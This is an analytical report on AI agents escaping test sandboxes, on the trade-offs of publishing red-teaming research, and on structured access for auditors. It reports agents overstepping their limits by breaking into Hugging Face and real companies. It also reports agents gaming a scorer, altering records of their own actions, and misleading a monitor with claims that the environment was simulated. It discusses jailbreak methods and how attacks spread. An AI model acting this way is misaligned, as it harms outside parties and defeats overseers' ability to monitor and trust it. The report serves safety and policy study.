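People could have limited the harm by noticing sooner. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. OpenAI's software for checking models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour covered many training runs but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

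More human reviewers would not be enough. In Anthropic's widened search, a simple first scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each record and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them. Companies therefore need automated monitors, but those also make mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim, in the model's written reasoning, that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

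The opposite happened with the internal research model, where the monitor caught the incident, but probably only because the model had written about the harm it had caused. A monitor that judges the actions both with and without the reasoning would be harder to mislead than one that judges them only one way.

### Where outside reviewers differ

OpenAI said in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the behaviour in more detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the agents could already produce the flag for any task when they attacked Hugging Face. The agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked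 so that they could make it accept answers obtained by cheating. Some agents also altered records of their own actions.

In its August account, OpenAI comes closer to this explanation. It still describes the search for solutions as a primary driver of the incident, but acknowledges that most agents already had the correct flag. It also says its scoring program never checked how an agent had obtained a flag, so the attack did not improve the results. The disagreement matters for prevention because keeping the answers off the internet might have removed the motive if the agents had wanted only the answers, but it would not stop agents from trying to deceive the scorer.

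The reviewers' account has weaknesses too. The three reviewers had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the reviewers do not think this agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Anthropic's experiments suggest the omission is significant, because a reminder about off-limits systems greatly changed what Mythos 5 did. Without the instructions, outsiders can't tell how clearly OpenAI set the limits that its agents crossed.

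Cotra told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments was a "losing battle", because agents will soon be better at finding holes. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. These views are compatible, because isolation can stop a model from using an open connection it comes across but is less reliable against a model that searches for a way out and becomes more capable with each version. Anthropic also wants models to behave well when a barrier fails, although its own pre-release checks had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 might behave.

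### Realism against containment

Testing a model in a sealed sandbox protects outsiders but may underestimate the model's abilities. A real attacker can read documentation online, download tools and choose among many targets. Suppose a model could complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks with an ordinary internet connection, but 15 of those require looking up information. It would score 45 in a sealed test. A developer that had decided to add stronger safeguards at a score of 50 would then release the model without them.

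Giving the model a live connection removes that error but puts outsiders at risk. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model a live connection in its test, and the model still took actions nobody had authorised. Realistic details can be dangerous even in a test meant to be sealed. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly because the fictional target had the same name.

Testing on a simulated internet avoids harming outsiders, but the results may not show how a model would behave on the real one. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might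 behave well on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from these rates, partly because the AI system running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

Simulations may also contribute to the unsafe behavior they are meant to measure. Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely in simulated environments may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real, then wrongly concluded that it was using a full replica of the internet. Better replicas would make that conclusion more plausible. Training therefore needs to teach models to avoid destructive actions outside the task even when an environment looks fake.

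### What changed by late 2026

In August Anthropic set new rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. Hacking tests should normally have no internet access, and testers must verify this before each test. They must also state which systems the model may access, confirm that every task has a solution and monitor the test live. Before the real test, they should ask the model to try to escape its sandbox. They should supervise this trial closely and preferably run it inside a second sandbox, because it carries the same danger as the real test.

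Those rules still allowed internet access for tests that needed it, if Anthropic and the testers could reliably stop a model that went beyond its limits. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had submitted real online forms and worked around websites' restrictions. These cases show that a model can affect outsiders without breaking into anything.

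OpenAI announced on October 23 that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company cited the limits of current alignment research, monitoring and internet security. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for both training and evaluation. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. The developer finding such weaknesses is better than a model finding them during an ordinary run, but the results support Cotra's warning about relying on barriers alone.

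OpenAI supplements sandboxes with monitoring and with safeguards that block a model's actions, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases automatically. That would take the decision away from on-call staff, who saw an alert on June 27 and let the test continue.

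These changes have slowed research. In August OpenAI reported significant costs and delays, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models, which interrupted an independent check on them.

Making these tests safer can also make them less accurate, which is harder to see. Offline tests can't directly show how a model behaves on live websites, which a developer needs to know before releasing a model that browses the web. If a monitor ends a run as soon as the model probes its sandbox, the developer can't see how far the model could have gone. Requiring every task to have a known solution removes one cause of reckless behaviour, but it may exclude the hardest tasks, which are the most likely to reveal a new ability. If OpenAI dropped the 198 unsolved tasks from ExploitGym,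 it would have 700 left, all of which at least one of its models had already solved.

Developers can recover some of this information without exposing the public. They can measure hacking ability offline on a wide range of purpose-built targets, and run live tests only on systems whose owners have agreed. They can also limit unsolved tasks to a small number of closely watched runs, in which the model can stop and report failure without losing marks. For ordinary hacking tests, it is reasonable to accept a somewhat less accurate score to keep strangers' systems out of the experiment, as long as developers allow for the error when they decide which safeguards a model needs.

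### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
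- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The last category applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so not all testing is exempt. ExploitGym is designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception, so the exception may not cover the Hugging Face incident. Some of the agents altered records of their actions, but OpenAI could argue that this targeted an automated scorer and not the company's own monitoring. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

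Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less well, because the company found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence. SB 53's thresholds for harm leave a larger gap. A model under test can break into a company, take its data and delete records without triggering a report under the law if nobody is hurt and the damage stays below the catastrophic level. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may still apply.

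The law also does little to bring out early warnings. An agent that reaches the internet without permission but harms nobody would not normally count as a reportable incident, so OpenAI probably did not have to report what it observed in May. The deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that rarely checks its records can report later than one that checks them daily.

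State officials can still investigate afterwards. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A reporting rule that covered unauthorised access to any outside system, whether or not anyone was hurt, would have applied to the Hugging Face attack and all four of Anthropic's incidents. It would have applied to the warnings from May and June only if it also covered escapes that had not yet harmed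 anyone.

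## Published red-teaming and the spread of attacks

Red-teamers who find a way past a model's safeguards have to decide how much to tell the public. Publishing the attack may help developers block it, but can also give the attack to people who would never have found it themselves.

### What a red-teaming paper can release

A paper can reveal that an attack exists, explain its general idea, print examples or include working code. Each additional detail saves an attacker work, but it also gives defenders more information.

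| What the paper releases | What an attacker still has to do | What a defender can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that an attack exists | Find it | Start looking for it |
| The general idea | Work out the details and test them | Look for related weaknesses |
| Examples | Copy them | Block them and train a detector on them |
| Working code | Run it | Test other models and check whether a fix works |

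Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain that publication makes the most difference to people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who benefits therefore depends on what is published. A new insight helps skilled groups that could not quite have reached it alone. Releasing the code mainly helps people with less skill, because skilled groups could write it themselves after reading the paper.

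Even an unskilled attacker may be able to use a published example of a jailbreak. It is often just text that anyone can copy and paste, and a "universal" jailbreak works with many different harmful requests. An example of a software flaw, by contrast, may only make a program crash, and turning that into an attack can take expertise. An AI developer can block the published jailbreaks, but code that generates new ones may remain useful.

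### Why openness suits software

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the weights of the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile.

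Security researchers usually publish the software flaws they find, at least after warning the maker. Shevlane and Dafoe think this often helps defenders more than attackers, for reasons particular to software. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so they learn less from publication.

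Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices and apartment buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a design for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbours protect themselves.

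Whether publishing a flaw reduces its exploitation can depend on how quickly the developer fixes it. Suppose five attackers know about a flaw and will exploit it for 12 months if nobody publishes it, a total of 5 × 12 = 60 attacker-months. Publication raises the number of attackers to 60 but prompts the developer to fix the flaw. If the fix takes two weeks, the total falls to 30 attacker-months. If it takes a month, the total stays at 60, and if it takes six months, the total rises to 360.

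Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science. They were thinking mainly of people who use AI to deceive others, such as criminals who had faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. Their conclusion applies less directly to red-teaming, because a jailbreak exploits a flaw in a product that its developer can try to fix, whereas engineers cannot fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

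### How models differ from software

Developers rarely have a quick and complete fix for a jailbreak. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) explains that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. A developer can update a separate detector much faster, but the detector only blocks attempts to use the weakness and does not remove it. Image-recognition systems have also been hard to protect. Researchers had studied attacks on them for years, but by 2023 developers almost never used the best defences, which were slow, made the systems less accurate and usually stopped only a narrow range of attacks.

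The same attack can work on models from several companies. This makes publication more hazardous, because a paper about one company's model may expose other companies that have had no warning. But it also makes a private report to one company less useful, since the rest remain vulnerable. Widely shared software components create a similar problem, although their makers can usually find and replace the faulty code.

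Nobody can recall published weights or force users to update them, so with an open model the exposure in the invented example would last indefinitely instead of for months. Even so, a published jailbreak may add little to the danger, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Some open models rarely refused anyway. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found that Dolly, an early open model, answered about 86% of forbidden questions without any jailbreak.

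### How often attackers use disclosed software flaws

The best figures on what happens after disclosure come from software. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. That was more than twice the total for 2025, but the share exploited by attackers had stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck, a security company cited by the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck's July figure for flaws discovered by AI was about 1%, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

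Attackers ignore most disclosed flaws, but if they exploit a steady share, the number they exploit grows as disclosures increase. At 1.4%, they would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. Google's threat researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, presumably because they use a different definition, but they also see an increase. They found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

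Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to faster attacks on flaws that were already public, rather than to a surge in attacks on unknown ones. They think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, in which case attackers can learn even from a fix. In one example, an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. This speed appears to be common. Pogorelec (2026) reports on data from the security company Rapid7 in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

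The 1.4% figure is a poor estimate of the risk of publishing a working attack. It covers every recorded flaw, including those in obscure software and those announced with little detail. An attack on a popular product, with code attached, would probably attract much more interest. Exploitation after disclosure also does not prove that disclosure caused it, since some attackers might have found the flaw anyway. A fair test would compare similar flaws with and without published code.

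Much of what looks like published attack code is also worthless. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups that year, 87% of their total for all of 2025. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that the most common reason for rejecting a posting on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, was that it contained no exploit code. AI-written fake exploits were common for the most publicised flaws. Counting postings therefore overstates how many attacks are available, although the fakes also waste defenders' time.

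### Jailbreaks in circulation

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

Five of the jailbreaks succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for more than 240 days, so public exposure had not led to a quick fix. In November 2023 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT against which 71% of the jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. But the most effective ones still worked 48% of the time, and lightly altered versions worked up to 86% of the time.

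Shen and colleagues measured how jailbreaks spread and whether they worked, but not how much harm people did with them. Their data don't show how many of the jailbreaks began in research papers. Hobbyists could clearly share and refine attacks without academic help, which weakens the case for blaming researchers. It also means withholding a paper would have left many working jailbreaks online.

### The automated jailbreaks of 2023

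*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) showed that a program could generate jailbreaks, which people had mostly written by hand until then. The program developed its attacks on small, openly available models, and some also worked on commercial models that Zou and colleagues could reach only through a public interface.

| Model in 2023 | Success rate of the attacks |
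|---|---|
| Vicuna (open) | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Up to 84% |
| PaLM 2 | 66% |
| Claude | 2.1% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT. If so, how well an attack transfers depends partly on what the models have in common, and publishing an attack exposes some developers more than others.

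"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) disclosed its attack in full, explaining the method and providing working code. Before publication, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Other researchers soon developed further automated attacks, and defenders began using the published ones in their tests.

The release does not seem to have led most people who misuse chatbots to use automated attacks. Someone who can copy a working jailbreak from a website has little reason to run research code. Piet and colleagues left automated attacks out of their main study because they considered them rarer, more expensive and harder to use than handwritten ones. They assumed this rather than measuring it, but it fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that attackers gain only from knowledge they can apply.

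The success rates from 2023 can't be used to judge current models, but developers still treat universal jailbreaks as a threat. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for one that defeats its biological safeguards to $50,000, covering GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The offer suggests that OpenAI thinks such attacks may exist, but it doesn't show how hard they are to find. Zhang and colleagues' trial with novices suggests that ordinary users may not need a universal jailbreak.

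The earlier episode is also a weak precedent for publishing now. A jailbreak is only as dangerous as the model it unlocks, and models in 2023 could give far less help with biology or hacking than current ones can. Code that did little harm in 2023 could do much more if it worked on a current model.

### When several groups have the same finding

A researcher who keeps an attack secret can't stop someone else from publishing it. If ten groups independently hold the same finding and each has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does so is

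1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

With 20 groups, the overall chance is 88%. To keep it down to 10% with ten groups, each group would have to limit its own chance to about 1%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that groups deciding independently can publish too many findings that should have stayed private, even if everyone means well. Each group estimates whether publishing an attack would do more good than harm, and some estimates will be too favourable. If nine groups judge the attack too dangerous to publish and the tenth disagrees, the tenth can still publish it.

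Bostrom and colleagues propose that each group give weight to what the others would decide, rather than act on its own judgement alone. If publication required at least six of the ten groups to agree, the chance of publication would fall from 65% to about 1 in 6,800. The rule would also suppress useful findings if most of the groups were too cautious. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the principle.

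Two features of red-teaming weaken the calculation. First, groups read the same papers and talk to one another, so their decisions are not independent. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of publication would still be 10%. Second, if ten groups have reached a finding separately, capable attackers could probably reach it too, so publishing it adds less danger than publishing something only one group could have found.

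Researchers sometimes argue that they may as well publish because somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning because every group could use it to excuse the same harmful decision. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their test is hard to apply when groups don't know about each other, and researchers who discover an attack can't always ask around without revealing that it exists.

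### What publication gives defenders

Publication puts pressure on developers who might otherwise ignore a private warning. Shen and colleagues notified five organisations, including OpenAI. By the time they submitted their paper, they had received an acknowledgement only from the research group LMSYS, although they also report that the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT was investigating.

Other researchers need enough detail about an attack to check claims about it. A developer may say that it has fixed a jailbreak when it has only blocked the published examples, and a red-teamer may exaggerate a weakness that rarely works. Outsiders can test both claims if they have the examples or the code. A general description is safer to publish, but it makes errors by the developer or the red-teamer harder to catch.

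The clearest measured benefit of publishing attacks is in training detectors. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks from 2023, many of them from a public website where users had voted for the ones that worked. They trained a detector on the first month's data and tested it on later attacks. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When set to flag one harmless request in 1,000, a detector that retrained itself every week on new prompts missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while one without retraining missed 4%.

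So the website that spread the attacks also supplied the material for blocking them. The results probably overstate how well the defence works, because Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector and used votes instead of real traffic to estimate how common each jailbreak was. Retraining works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones, so for unfamiliar attacks they built a second tool that checks whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer questions it should refuse. It caught some automated jailbreaks, including the kind that Zou and colleagues had published, but it raised more false alarms.

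Publishing a defence can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an AI system called Grover, which could write fake news articles and detect them. Articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them. Anyone with a copy of a detector can test attacks against it in private until one gets through. Releasing a collection of old jailbreaks therefore carries less risk than releasing the detector a company uses.

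### Legal protection for testers

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, point out that the terms of service of leading AI companies banned much of the testing outside researchers do to find weaknesses, including jailbreaking. Companies could close a tester's account or sue, for example under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works.

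The ban can make disclosure worse as well as rarer. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who shared results only with close contacts because they were unsure what they could safely publish, and others who chose to study less sensitive problems. This account rests on informal discussions among people who already did such research, so, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, it can't establish how many others the rules deterred.

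They proposed two commitments. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, either through advance approval by an independent body, such as a university, or through a fair appeals process. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* reports that none of seven leading developers offered it in full at the time.

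Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal promise would not help malicious users, because it covers only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. This argument is persuasive for lawsuits, which probably deter honest researchers more than criminals. Protecting accounts from suspension is harder, because a developer has to tell a tester from an attacker while both are sending harmful requests. An exempt account would also need the same protection against theft as an auditor's account.

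Since then, developers have offered some protection and more money, but they often require confidentiality. OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public programme that pays for reports of safety problems, such as attacks that hijack an AI agent, but it excludes jailbreaks. A separate private programme offers the $50,000 reward, and its members must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier scheme that paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system.

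In its general policy on security flaws, as of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but it decides who qualifies in its ["sole determination"]. Longpre and colleagues criticised that kind of wording two years earlier. Anthropic also asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it confirms in writing that they may, and the policy itself sets no deadline for that confirmation. Its reward programme excludes jailbreaks, which researchers can report to a separate address.

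In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, published a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to relax some of their terms of service for it, and to support researchers if somebody else sues them over authorised work (HackerOne, 2026). The promise covers only systems the adopter owns or controls, and it can't bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

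Paying researchers for confidential reports gives a developer time to act before an attack spreads, but it removes much of the pressure to act. It also means that other companies with models vulnerable to the same attack don't hear about it. A contract that let researchers warn those companies, and publish at least a general account after a fixed period, would keep more of the benefit of their work.

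## Structured access

Structured access lets approved people use a model for set purposes through a controlled channel, while the developer keeps the model. An auditor can then do much of the work that would otherwise require a copy of the weights, and the developer can watch or stop that work. The drawback is that the auditor needs the developer's permission and usually works where the developer can see.

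### From staged release to controlled use

After the dispute over its staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI tried a different way of limiting misuse. In 2020 it kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and let approved customers use it through an interface. It allowed some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, and banned others, such as writing spam. It judged the rest case by case.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this kind of arrangement its name and used GPT-3 as an early example. Shevlane classed the GPT-2 release as selective disclosure, because anyone who downloaded a version could alter it and use it for anything. With GPT-3, OpenAI could monitor its customers, cut off those who broke the rules and change the rules later.

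A model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use, and Shevlane argues that releasing only part of the file rarely prevents bad uses while allowing good ones. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies, by publishing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either couldn't get replies from it or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. Controlling how people use the model works better, but only if the developer also stops them from altering or copying it.

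Shevlane was thinking mainly of customers. Auditors are harder to serve, because they often need to look inside a model or change it. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access safety researchers need (*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2023). They divided access into five kinds: sending inputs and reading outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and getting information about the model, such as its training data.

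In Bucknall and Trager's sample of safety research, 26 of the 37 papers by company researchers studied only models that the researchers had internal access to. Only one of the 18 academic papers did so, while ten used open models and five used an API. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. The sample probably exaggerates the companies' share of safety research, because it started from the publications of five AI laboratories and added papers that cited them.

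Seven interviewees, all academics, said a lack of access could determine which projects they took on. Missing information also led to mistakes. One researcher attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then learned after publication that the model had never been trained that way.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for trusted outsiders. It would show output probabilities, allow fine-tuning, give details of how the developer trained the model, and offer related models of different sizes. It would also keep old versions available so that other researchers could repeat earlier results.

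### Running a controlled audit

An audit under structured access starts with vetting the people who will carry it out. Bucknall and Trager suggest giving the most sensitive access only to researchers who have earned more trust, signed confidentiality agreements and shown that their own security is good enough. A board separate from the company's research teams would weigh each application. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that it is hard to decide fairly who counts as a researcher. A strict test of trust may also favour people the company already knows.

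The developer and the auditor agree on the purpose of the audit, and the auditor gets the least access needed for it. Checking whether filters block a type of request requires only queries, but checking whether a model has recognised a test may require access to its activations. An auditor looking for unknown faults also needs a quick way to request more access.

Once the two sides have chosen a channel, the developer logs what the auditor does. The log can reveal a stolen account, for example one that suddenly sends a hundred times as many queries as usual. But the log also gives the developer a record of the auditor's tests.

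When the audit ends, the developer closes the accounts and deletes any altered copies of the model. The main advantage of structured access over sending out a copy is that the developer can withdraw it, but auditors keep what they have learned. Brundage and colleagues therefore want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms.

Evaluators can't test a model properly if their access ends too soon. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of its first year or so of testing, allows one to two weeks for even the lightest automated checks, including quality control and reporting. The most thorough tests, with expert red-teaming and sometimes trials with people, can take several weeks. By that standard, the two evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had barely enough time for a light check.

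### What each channel allows

The four main channels differ in how much the auditor can do and in what can still leak.

| Channel | What the auditor can do | What can still leak | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Ask questions and read the answers | The model's abilities, through distillation | Every question and answer |
| Research API | Also run approved analyses on the model's internals | Design details, and anything hidden in the results | The auditor's code and results |
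| Secure room at the developer's offices | Study internal records on the developer's machines and question staff | Whatever the auditor remembers | Most of the auditor's work |
| Evaluator embedded in the company | Follow models and decisions over months | Trade secrets from across the company | Most of the evaluator's work, and his or her working relationships |

A research API can protect internals well because an auditor can often use them without seeing them. Bucknall and Trager note that someone can train a probe on a model's activations without being able to read their exact values. Suppose an auditor wants to check 3,000 replies for lies, using one layer of the illustrative model described earlier. Exporting that layer's average activations would take 49 megabytes. If the probe runs on the developer's machines and returns a four-byte score for each reply, the auditor takes away only

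3,000 × 4 = 12,000 bytes.

A dishonest auditor could write code that hides pieces of the weights in the scores, but copying a terabyte that way would take more than 80 million runs. A short training secret could fit into a single run, though, so somebody has to review the code. Even when the auditor is honest, the code may leak some design details. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that researchers could map what a model's parts do without seeing the weights, while another expected any such system to reveal the number and size of those parts.

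OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a review in which the developer gives the auditor fake versions of its data and models, and the auditor writes an analysis that works on them. The developer reads the code and, if it approves, runs the analysis on the real system and releases the answer. This lets the auditor ask questions that the designers of an ordinary API did not foresee. But the developer can refuse an awkward question, and reading the code shows it what the auditor is looking for. An auditor working with fake data also can't see what is odd about the real data, and investigators often find unexpected things by noticing such oddities. OpenMined is promoting its own software, and its worked example analyses records of users' activity, not a model's internals.

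Governments have long used secure rooms for confidential statistics. OpenMined describes US research centres where approved researchers leave their electronics outside, work at a secure computer and leave without their results. An employee then reviews the project, runs the final code and sends them the output. An AI developer could show auditors far more in such a room than it would send them, because they couldn't memorise a terabyte of weights. But they could remember a training method, so Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

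Findings from visits also soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its models and software. An embedded evaluator could notice such changes and also study models that the company uses internally but never releases. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small number of embedded evaluators, who would have extensive access, with a larger group of auditors, who would be more independent but see less. An evaluator who shares an office with a company's staff for a year, and needs their goodwill to get answers, may find it harder to criticise them.

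### What the OpenAI investigators could establish

The outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an example of secure-room access. In Goyal and colleagues' critical account of its terms, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to keep to seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

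Wijk and colleagues, who carried out the investigation, confirm all of this, but their account makes some of the terms look more reasonable. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, then invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. OpenAI said the main model was also unavailable to its own researchers because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The precaution was sensible, but it meant nobody outside the company could rerun the model with different instructions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, to see what would have stopped it.

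The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The agreement left out three topics from METR's earlier proposal for such investigations: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another one. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' use of message boards in May and their later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems.

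The return visits greatly improved the evidence. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check how complete this was, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because the sample was small, as much as 3% of the activity could have come from agents missing from the set even if they had traced every message. The method also can't detect messages that were missing from the copy of the board OpenAI gave them. Even so, it is a good example of an auditor testing the developer's evidence.

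Several findings would have been hard to establish without inside access. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The agents had instructions to solve each task using only one specified flaw. This detail partly fills the gap Forlini noticed in OpenAI's own report, although the investigators did not publish the instructions in full. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The investigators' search found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

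Other conclusions rest on trust. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no evidence to the contrary, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They couldn't rule out that agents had successfully altered some records. They also left some details uncertain because they were writing away from OpenAI's offices and could no longer check the material.

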